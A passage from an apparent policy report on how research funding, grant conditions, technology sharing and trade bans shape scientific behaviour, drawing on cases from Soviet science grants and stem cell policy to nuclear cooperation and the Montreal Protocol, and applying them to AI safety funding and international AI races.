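Targeted money may still be well spent. The $4 million would still pay for research, and Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He was less favourable in the 2018 version, where he judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. His measure depends on earlier publications, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of attracting a student who has none. That cost should be lower, because a student has no laboratory to re-equip and less to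 unlearn.

### Five hundred dollars and a year's salary

Much smaller grants had a large effect in the former Soviet Union, where scientists had few other sources of money. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Many leading scientists left for the United States and Europe, and thousands of others gave up science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002).

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. The first programme of his International Science Foundation gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, roughly a year's salary at the time, for a total of about $13 million. Applicants needed three publications in leading journals since 1988 and had to confirm that they intended to spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked whether they did.

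Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the publication rule to measure what the grants achieved. She compared scientists just on either side of the cutoff, because recipients as a whole had published more than other scientists to begin with. For example, a physicist with three papers would have qualified if the first came out in 1988, but not if it came out in 1987. Two such physicists are likely to be very similar apart from the grant.

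Some eligible scientists never applied, so she also had to adjust for the share who received a grant. Suppose that scientists just inside the cutoff later published 0.2 more papers on average than those just outside, and were 20 percentage points more likely to have received a grant. If the grant caused the whole difference in papers, it added an average of one paper per recipient (0.2 divided by 0.2).

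The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, led significantly more of them to stay in science and had lasting effects. In the 2011 working paper, Ganguli found that the effect on staying was strongest outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer well-paid alternatives. In Moscow, the grants seem to have discouraged emigration. A second grant, of $1,000 for the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists, seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate later, perhaps because it kept them productive enough to find posts abroad.

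Ganguli counted people as staying in science if they published at least one paper in the period, so someone who kept a laboratory job but published nothing would count as leaving. The results also describe scientists near the cutoff and may not hold for the best or the weakest.

Part of the contrast with Myers's virologist is that she could apply for other NIH grants, while a physicist in a provincial Russian city in 1993 might have had no other offer. Soros also paid scientists to continue the work they knew, which is much easier than switching to new work. Ganguli suggests that studies in rich countries usually find small effects because researchers who lose one grant can find another.

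### Civilian work for weapons scientists

Western governments worried that Soviet weapons scientists might work for other countries. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to do civilian research.

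A team at a Russian institute would propose a project, such as a new vaccine or a way to monitor pollution, usually with a foreign partner. Former weapons scientists had to make up a large part of the team. After the Russian government approved the proposal, the governments that financed the Center decided whether to fund it. The Center then paid the scientists directly, free of tax, for the time they spent on the project, so an institute director could not divert their wages. Auditors could visit to check how the team used the money.

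Most of the scientists worked on these projects for only part of the year and kept their posts at their institutes. The Center therefore could not stop them from also working on Russia's own weapons. Its main purpose was to give them less reason to sell their knowledge abroad.

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether this worked by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, an account of Ball's 2004 lecture, puts the figure at 12 per cent among scientists who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest.

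With about 300 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. But the two groups may have differed before anyone received a grant. A biologist who speaks English and has friends in the West is more likely to win a Western grant, and probably less likely to want to move to North Korea. Because Ball and Gerber did not assign the grants at random, they could not fully separate the effect of the money from such differences.

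The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* reports that Russian grants did not make the same difference as Western ones. If income alone kept scientists away from these countries, Russian money should have helped too. Regular contact with Western colleagues may have mattered more, though different kinds of scientists could also have applied for each type of grant.

The survey in Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* excluded scientists at the centre of the nuclear weapons programme because Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes. The US State Department paid for the survey through the ISTC programme, which the survey was meant to evaluate. And a scientist who told an interviewer that he would consider moving to Iran might never have gone. The article's case for the programmes therefore rests on good evidence about attitudes but only indirect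 evidence about the spread of weapons.

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center and did so in 2015, when the Center moved to Kazakhstan. By then the Russian government could pay its own scientists, and the foreign funders had lost most of their influence.

### When a government stops paying

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government paid for.

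Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the policy's effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They compared how many papers by American and by foreign authors cited key stem cell discoveries, and did the same for discoveries in fields the policy did not affect. If American work fell behind in stem cells but kept pace in the other fields, the policy was the likely cause.

American output of stem-cell research was 35 to 40 per cent lower than would otherwise have been expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then shrank. Researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. Rich universities could raise private money to buy a second set of equipment, while scientists at other universities could join projects in countries with looser rules. In 2004 California's voters also approved $3 billion for stem-cell research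 in their state.

The funding limit therefore delayed the research and changed who did it. That might satisfy a government that only wants to avoid paying for work its citizens oppose. It is less reassuring when the research is dangerous, because work that moves abroad may be harder to supervise.

Out of concern for safety, the US government paused new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better able to spread through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. The New York Times reported that the pause affected 21 projects and that the NIH later exempted 10. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with a special review of risky proposals before funding.

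There seems to be no study of the pause like the one by Furman, Murray and Stern, so it is unclear how much of the work moved to other countries or to private funders. The exemptions do show how hard it is to define dangerous research. For example, scientists studying MERS wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments, which could count as making it more dangerous to mammals.

A broader policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. In July, *Science* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of studies of pathogens. The White House's science office had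 120 days to produce the new policy but missed the September deadline.

The 2025 order sets stricter penalties than the 2014 pause. If a researcher breaks the rules, the government can hold the employer responsible and deny it federal money for life sciences for up to five years. The order also called for officials to draw up a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money. Under the 2014 pause, the government could only ask scientists to stop such research.

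### Conditions that go beyond the grant

The idea of holding the whole institution responsible goes back to the 1970s, when biologists learned to move genes between organisms. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, and some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

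A university that receives any NIH support for this kind of research must apply the guidelines to all of it, including privately funded projects. If one laboratory breaks them, the NIH can suspend or end funding for other projects at the same university. If that laboratory has a grant of $500,000 and its university receives $200 million a year from the NIH, the university has 400 times as much to lose. The NIH is unlikely to take all of it away, but even a small risk gives the university a good reason to supervise its scientists.

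Individual scientists also faced penalties for breaches. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. He lost NIH grants and gave up his position as head of a division. The experiments took place abroad, but the NIH could still punish him because he depended on its money at home.

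The guidelines did not bind private companies without NIH funding, though many followed them voluntarily. But in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on everyone working there, including companies. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. It could do this without new legislation, which is an advantage when knowledge of the risks is changing quickly. It is hard to say how much the threat of losing funding improved compliance, since biologists had asked for restraint themselves.

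The Human Genome Project required scientists to share data earlier than was usually in their interest. Researchers normally keep their data until they have published a paper, but in February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should release new stretches of human DNA sequence within about a day. The main funders then made this a requirement. Anyone could check compliance by looking in a public database.

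In a 2018 history of the rule, Kathryn Maxson Jones, Rachel Ankeny and Robert Cook-Deegan explain that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had data policies that conflicted with the rule, but had to make exceptions to stay in the project. A laboratory that refused to follow the rule could hardly find another funder for the same work.

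The rule did not bind Celera, a private company that began a rival project in 1998. Celera could use the public data while charging for access to its own. In a 2013 article, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had always been in the public domain. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

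### University research on AI

Much of this evidence should apply to AI researchers in universities, who also compete for grants and build careers on publications. Changing subject may be easier for them than for biologists. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a computer scientist can use much the same machines to study how to speed up a model or how to explain its decisions. Skills, habits and reputation are still hard to transfer to a new subject.

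Funders should therefore begin with people whose work is already close to AI safety, such as specialists in computer security or in proving that software is correct, who need to change relatively little. At Myers's prices, even the Alignment Project's largest normal grant, about $1.35 million, would not pay for a 30 per cent change of direction, though it might pay for a smaller one.

A funder could also pay for the move to a new subject. Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. An AI fund could offer statisticians a year's salary to study safety and work alongside people in the field, without asking for results. Some recipients would return to their old subject afterwards, so the fund would do best to offer the most promising several more years of support. The effects Myers measured faded in four to five years, and many AI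 safety grants are shorter than that.

A funder could also use Myers's method as a partial check on whether researchers have changed their work or only their vocabulary, by comparing the full text of a team's papers from before and after the grant. If only the introductions mention safety, the grant has changed the work very little.

The 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund could serve as a comparison group for such a test, but the samples are small. If half of the unfunded teams went on to work on AI safety, about 70 per cent of the 60 funded teams would have to do so for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. Even then, the difference may exist because the institute picked the teams that were keenest on the subject. A lottery among proposals of similar quality would give a much clearer answer.

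Public funders could also copy the recombinant DNA guidelines and apply safety conditions to all AI research at a university that accepts their money. This would be most useful in biology, where academic and non-profit groups build some of the leading AI tools. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, for example, has released widely used models for designing proteins. When the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, trained its Evo 2 model on DNA from across the living world, it voluntarily left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A funder could make that precaution a condition of its grants.

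Withdrawing money would work less well. If a government stopped funding a risky kind of AI research, universities with rich donors or company partners could continue it, as elite universities did with stem cell research. Researchers at poorer universities would be more likely to stop, or to move to a company where the government's conditions do not apply.

### Frontier developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI are more like Celera than a university laboratory. They fund their research with revenue and private investment, so a government cannot stop it by cancelling a grant. It also cannot easily hire their staff. Soros could offer a Russian physicist a year's salary for $500, but the Alignment Project's entire budget would cover only a year of share-based pay for about 24 OpenAI employees, at the company's average.

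The ISTC's method of paying scientists for part-time civilian work would face the same problem. Russian institutes could barely pay their staff, so they let them take part. An AI company can keep its researchers fully occupied and forbid them to work for anyone else.

Government contracts offer more leverage than grants. Suppose the hypothetical company with sales of $50 billion a year earns $1 billion of that from government customers, and half of that $1 billion is profit. If it had to follow safety rules in all its research to keep those contracts, it should accept any rules that cost less than $500 million a year. Skipping three months of tests gained it $625 million, so even if it was certain to be caught, it would lose money by skipping them only if it lost the contracts for more than 15 months. The threat would also work only if the government wanted safer research more than it wanted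 the company's products.

The funders closest in position to the NIH and the Wellcome Trust are private companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have invested heavily in OpenAI or Anthropic, and they also supply much of the computing power those companies use. If these investors agreed to require developers to publish safety results, a developer that refused would struggle to replace them. But while the genome project's funders wanted the data to be free, these investors want to make money, and some compete with the companies they finance.

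Grants can still reach frontier developers indirectly, because the companies hire from universities and read their papers. If a government pays for a doctorate in AI safety, the graduate may join a developer's safety team and bring methods the company would not have developed alone. The graduate might instead take a better-paid job making the next model more capable, since many of the skills are the same. Ganguli could follow scientists through their publications for years after a $500 grant. But a graduate who joins an AI company may never publish again, so the funder would have to ask where its former students work and what they do there.

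## Does sharing technology win restraint or spread the danger?

Some of the AI safety researchers a government trains may go on to build more capable models. The nuclear powers have worried about something similar since the 1950s, when they began to train foreign physicists and sell reactors abroad. They hoped that countries with access to nuclear energy would agree not to build weapons, but an engineer who can run a reactor knows part of what a weapons programme needs.

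### The nuclear bargain

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology, an idea known as "Atoms for Peace". Four years later, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use it for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which other members should help them obtain.

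*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 on a draft treaty that only stopped weapons technology from spreading. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and the superpowers could not ignore them because some could have built a bomb within a few years. The final text added a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

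The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping the countries that signed and was willing to help some that did not. Suppliers became stricter after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. From 1978 the United States allowed nuclear exports only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. Stafford and Trager cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons's finding that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

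The IAEA cannot punish a country that breaks its promise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency's inspectors report to a Board of Governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA also runs its own technical cooperation programme. It sends experts, trains local staff and supplies equipment, mostly for medicine, farming, water management and radiation safety. Members fund the programme mainly through voluntary contributions. The agency sets a yearly target, which was about €90 million in the early 2020s, and suggests a share for each member based on its UN dues. The regular budget, which members have to pay, funds inspections, and developing countries have long complained about this difference.

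A recipient pays 5 per cent of the cost of its national programme. It also signs an agreement to use the help only for peaceful purposes, follow safety standards and protect nuclear material from theft. It does not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined, still receives help.

If about 150 countries shared €90 million a year equally, each would get €600,000. No government is likely to give up nuclear weapons for that. The chance to buy reactors and fuel is worth far more, and suppliers now offer it only to countries that accept inspection. The programme also gives the IAEA competing goals. Patrick Roberts, in a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, notes that the agency is supposed to promote nuclear power, prevent military use and improve safety, without a clear order of priority.

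### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that the help makes a later weapons programme cheaper, so a government needs less provocation to begin one.

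According to Stafford and Trager, Fuhrmann's study also found that countries were less likely to start a weapons programme after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The results are therefore stronger evidence against unconditional help than against help that requires inspection.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries that received aid with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, and includes processes that can also produce material for a bomb. Most of what the agency funds, such as radiotherapy clinics, has no such use, so the finding is not evidence against it.

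The effect of civilian nuclear help is hard to isolate because countries don't receive it at random. Suppose ten of 100 countries secretly want a bomb. All ten sign civilian nuclear agreements because a reactor is good cover, and 30 of the others sign because they want electricity. If four of the ten then start weapons programmes, 10 per cent of recipients have started one, compared with none of the other 60 countries, even though the help changed nobody's plans. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth and known enemies, but not for an intention it keeps secret.

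Fuhrmann argued in his article that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Four scholars responded in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has found in his own research that the main danger comes from "sensitive" help, such as plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. If he is right, suppliers can safely sell ordinary power reactors as long as they don't supply those plants.

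*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) looks at power reactors instead of agreements. Its tables list 33 countries that built, began building or inherited a power reactor without already seeking nuclear weapons. Five of them (15 per cent) later sought weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of the roughly 160 other countries, twelve (about 8 per cent) sought them between 1954 and 2009.

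That difference depends on two doubtful cases. Iran had suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever intended to build a bomb. If Iran counts as a country without an energy programme and Argentina as one that never sought weapons, the figures become 9 and 8 per cent. In Miller's own statistical analysis, countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to get them once they had tried.

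Miller suggests that a reactor makes a country easier to watch and pressure. Its builders buy from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to notice something odd, and inspectors usually visit. Most reactors also need fuel that only a dozen countries made when he wrote, so a government that seeks a bomb risks losing its supply.

Governments that wanted to develop nuclear weapons secretly often did so without a nuclear energy programme. Israel built a reactor and a plutonium plant with French help in the late 1950s and 1960s, and American intelligence learned of its weapons programme only a few years later. In 1983 the CIA could not identify a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and thought one would depend heavily on a large foreign-supplied reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the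 Gulf War ended its programme in 1991.

Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often weaken a developing country's ability to build a bomb. One possible reason is that scientists who train abroad may stay there.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be partly right, because they measured different kinds of help. Training gives a country skills that nobody can take back, while a power station needs foreign fuel and parts for decades. Help may be safest when the recipient continues to depend on the supplier.

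Iran shows that even this can fail. It justified its enrichment plants as part of a civilian programme, which let it get close to bomb material while remaining in the treaty. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the system has failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

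### When a leader gains by sharing

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager use the nuclear bargain as a model for AI. They ask when the leader in a race would share knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stop racing.

In each period, two states decide whether to spend 1 on research, which produces a discovery with probability ν. A discovery earns α per period for ever, split equally if both states have it. Research can also cause an accident, with probability ϕ, in which both states lose λ. Each discovery beyond what the leader already knows has probability θ of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives τ per period and the other state loses κ.

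Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing.

One of their examples uses ν = 0.4, α = 0.9, θ = 0.1 and an expected accident cost (ϕ × λ) of 0.25. States value each period 5 per cent less than the one before, so an income that starts next period and lasts for ever is worth 19 times its amount (0.95/0.05). A laggard that rediscovers something the leader already knows gains 0.45 per period, worth 8.55 in total. Each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of achieving this, so it is worth 3.42 to the laggard, more than its cost of 1.25. The laggard will therefore keep researching even if it has no hope of winning.

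Under the bargain, a laggard that is far behind receives an older discovery whenever the leader makes a new one that is not transformative AI. The chance of this happening is 36 per cent in each period. The bargain is worth about 3.1 per period to the laggard, compared with 2.2 from its own research after costs, so it should accept.

The leader is harder to persuade, because it loses 8.55 on every discovery it shares. It gains by sharing only if it would lose more in a race, through the laggard's accidents and the danger of being overtaken. In the example, the winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is only one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides keep the bargain, but if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the bargain holds only when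 the gap is neither too small nor too large.

Surprisingly, high stakes help the bargain hold. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain however far behind it was, but the leader would always refuse because it would not fear losing enough. The Goldilocks effect also appears only when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain, and if they are worth a great deal, no bargain holds.

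The example also shows how sharing can make a race worse. If an outsider gives one discovery to a laggard that is two behind, the laggard becomes a serious contender and starts racing. The same gift to a laggard that is three behind would make a bargain possible. Help that closes the gap could also lead a laggard to start using a risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses such a technology only if it catches up with the leader.

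Sharing knowledge can work where paying the laggard to stay out of the race cannot. A leader that pays keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat and the payments can stop. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing before then. The leader would anticipate that and stop paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. An independent fund could partly avoid this problem if donors committed the money in advance, because the leader could not then stop the payments.

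Sharing can work even when monitoring is poor. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret and still receive the leader's discoveries. Cheating sometimes benefits the laggard, which destroys the bargain, but it doesn't if transformative AI is probably far away or if accidents are frequent or severe.

The hardest part to apply is measuring knowledge. Stafford and Trager do not study how real governments could measure the knowledge gap between the leader and its rivals, though they suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. In AI, rivals have often read or copied a method long before it is two years old, so offering them old research may not persuade them to show restraint. The nuclear case was easier because a country can run power stations without building a bomb, whereas the same AI model may be both the useful product and the dangerous one.

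The model may also explain why the UN has struggled to raise money for its proposed Global Fund on AI. The countries the fund would help are too far behind to threaten the leaders, so the leaders have little to gain from a bargain with them.

### CERN and ITER

Another way to share technology is to build it together. People who want a joint AI laboratory usually point to CERN's particle accelerators or the ITER fusion reactor.

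| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 European states in 1954; 25 states by 2025, including Israel | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States |
| What they pay | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year in total, in line with national income | The EU covers about 45 per cent of construction and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly by supplying parts |
| What they receive | A vote on the governing council, access for scientists, jobs and contracts | Work for their own industries and rights to use the project's technology |
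| Cost and delay | The Large Hadron Collider had a budget of 2.6 billion francs in 1995 and needed about 480 million more by 2001. It started in 2008 instead of 2005 | In 2006 members expected to pay about €5 billion and start in 2016. By 2024 the cost was above €20 billion and the start date was 2034 |
| Russia after 2022 | CERN suspended Russia's observer status and ended their cooperation agreement in November 2024 | Russia remains a full member and still supplies parts |

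CERN's delay was modest for a machine nobody had built before, although the machine broke down nine days after starting and took more than a year to repair. ITER is late partly because of how its members pay. Each wanted its own industry to learn to make the difficult parts, so factories on three continents produce pieces that must fit together to within millimetres. A joint AI laboratory that divided its work this way would probably finish its model several model generations late.

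CERN and ITER treated Russia differently largely because ITER depended on it more. Russia had never been a full member of CERN, which could continue without it. CERN did keep its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, so some scientists in Russia could still take part. ITER's founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia was making parts that the other members would have struggled to replace quickly. In November 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia shipped one of the reactor's giant magnets from St Petersburg.

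Founders of an AI laboratory would face the same choice. If every member supplies something essential, the project can survive a political crisis, but members cannot easily punish one that breaks the safety rules. If one member supplies almost everything, it can exclude the others, who have good reason to doubt that it will keep its promises.

Neither project is strong evidence that a shared laboratory can turn rivals into partners. CERN's founders included countries that had been at war nine years earlier, but most were already working together in other European organisations. ITER is stronger evidence, because it grew out of a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, when their countries were aiming thousands of warheads at each other. But its members took 21 years to sign the final agreement, and the United States left the project for several of those years. Fusion was also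 decades away from making money or changing the balance of power, so neither side gave up much by sharing it.

Israel and Iran are both members of SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that produces intense beams of light for research. Their scientists have continued to meet there, which is an achievement, but their governments still went to war in June 2025.

### Sharing computing power

A computing cluster is more awkward to share than a particle accelerator, because the chips that test a model for dangerous behaviour can also train a stronger one. If several governments shared 10,000 chips of the type Nvidia sold in 2023, the cluster could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 calculations, in about a month. This assumes each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second.

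The nuclear evidence suggests that governments should lend computing power instead of giving chips away. A country that owns chips can use them however it likes, but one that runs its work on a shared cluster needs permission each time, much as a reactor's owner keeps needing new fuel. Stafford and Trager mention a similar option, in which the leader lets the laggard use its technology over the internet without revealing how it works.

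The operator could also limit each project to 1,000 chips for one week. That would allow about 2.4 × 10^23 calculations, roughly a fortieth of the EU's threshold, which is enough for many safety experiments on existing models. But a team could save its half-trained model and continue under another project's name, so the operator would have to track models as well as chip hours. It might also require large models to stay on the cluster, because a team that can take its model elsewhere no longer depends on the operator.

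These limits would keep the cluster from adding much to the race, but they would not slow a leading developer that has its own chips. University researchers are the most likely to accept the conditions, and they could do more safety work with the extra computing power even if no company changed its plans.

### Sharing only safety methods

Governments could avoid part of the problem by sharing only their safety methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this with sharing permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about the basic idea behind these locks in the early 1960s. The paper argues that sharing AI safety methods would signal a wish to cooperate, and that if one state published a way to align AI with human intentions, others would probably adopt it.

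The lock is an unusually good case, because it makes a weapon safer without making it more destructive. Safety methods for AI often make systems more capable as well as safer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make sure such systems would do what people wanted. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users, and ChatGPT's success did much to speed up the AI race.

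Making research safer can also lead more countries to take part. With the discovery rate and discounting from Stafford and Trager's example, a distant laggard does research if a discovery's value, α, is greater than (1 + ϕλ)/3.8. Suppose the expected accident cost is 1 and a shared safety method cuts it to 0.5. The threshold for α then falls from about 0.53 to 0.39. If a discovery is worth 0.45, the laggard now does research too, and two states that each cause 0.5 of expected damage do as much harm as one did before. If α is above or below both thresholds, the laggard's choice doesn't change and the expected damage halves. Sharing safety methods is therefore likely to reduce harm in most cases, but it helps less where the risk of accidents was the main reason a country stayed out.

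The nuclear industry has shared safety knowledge without asking for restraint in return. After the Chernobyl disaster, companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, and they still review one another's plants. They had a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason, but unlike most nuclear operators, they compete for the same customers.

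Even this kind of sharing can arouse suspicion between rival governments. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material. The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. The exchange of AI testing methods that Bessent expected in November 2026 could run into the same trouble, since a developer can also use a good test for dangerous abilities to measure how close its own systems are to having them.

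## Do blacklists, trade bans and exclusion change behaviour?

When sharing resources does not lead to restraint, governments can withdraw benefits. They have refused to trade ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the ozone treaty, warned banks about countries that tolerate money laundering, shut universities out of research programmes and cut aid to states that wanted nuclear weapons. Some of these measures worked very well, but others had little effect, often because the target could manage without what it had lost.

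A government under such pressure has reason to give way if

V − S > C

where V is the value of what it would lose, S is the value of the best replacement and C is the cost of doing what the others want. Suppose a country earns $10 billion from a market, could earn $7 billion by selling elsewhere and would have to spend $4 billion to comply. Exclusion costs it only $3 billion, so it holds out. The excluding states could withhold something harder to replace, or they could pay more than $1 billion of the country's costs.

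### A trade ban and a fund to protect the ozone layer

Refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required rich countries to phase them out by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

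Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with states that have not joined. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from these states in 1990 and selling to them in 1993. They also stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and some other products containing CFCs from them. Members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was impractical, because a finished board shows no sign of the solvent. The proposed ban on products designed with uncertified AI has the same weakness.

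*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for the negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, gives two reasons for banning trade with non-members. The bans encourage states to join and stop outsiders from free riding. A ban also discourages chemical companies from moving to a non-member country and selling their CFCs back to the members.

To make the ban matter from the start, the founders required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption before the treaty could take effect. A country outside the treaty could still trade with members if it showed that it was already obeying the rules, much as the revised American shrimp ban let in turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries.

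The trade ban alone did not persuade many developing countries to join the treaty. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators, and rich countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer. The treaty therefore gave them an extra ten years to comply. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* explains that some still hesitated to ratify because they worried about the cost of compliance and its effect on their development. China and India, which had more than a third of the world's population, did not join.

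In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It can pay for new equipment that a refrigerator factory needs, for example, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million once China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and decisions need a majority of both groups. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, about a third of what the UN wants for its Global Fund on AI.

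The ban and the fund worked better together than either would have alone. Suppose a country would lose $30 million in exports by staying outside the treaty, but converting its factories would cost $50 million. With only the ban, the country would be better off staying out. With only the fund, donors would have to cover the whole $50 million. With both, the country gains by joining as soon as donors offer more than $20 million. The ban therefore makes the fund cheaper, and the fund makes the ban easier for poorer countries to accept. In practice, donors usually aimed to cover the full extra cost.

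By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty was meant to eliminate. The treaty's ban on trade with non-members seems to have contributed to this. South Korea, for example, had begun to expand its own CFC production, but it depended on exports and joined in 1992.

### Why it was cheap to give up CFCs

The treaty's supporters were also lucky in the chemicals they had to replace. Aerosol makers could use other gases that cost less. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or redesign the boards to need no cleaning. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. Replacing the chemicals in refrigerators was harder, but chemical companies had suitable substitutes on sale within a few years.

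A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to watch. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed regulation for years and then announced in 1988 that it would stop production. It was in a good position to sell the replacements, which were more expensive and harder for small competitors to make.

The United States also had little reason to free-ride. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. A government that expects to gain 50 times its costs by acting alone does not need a treaty to make it act, though it still wants others to join. American officials have not seen limits on AI research this way, partly because the costs would be immediate and nobody can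 estimate the benefits with similar confidence.

### How scientists caught the secret producers

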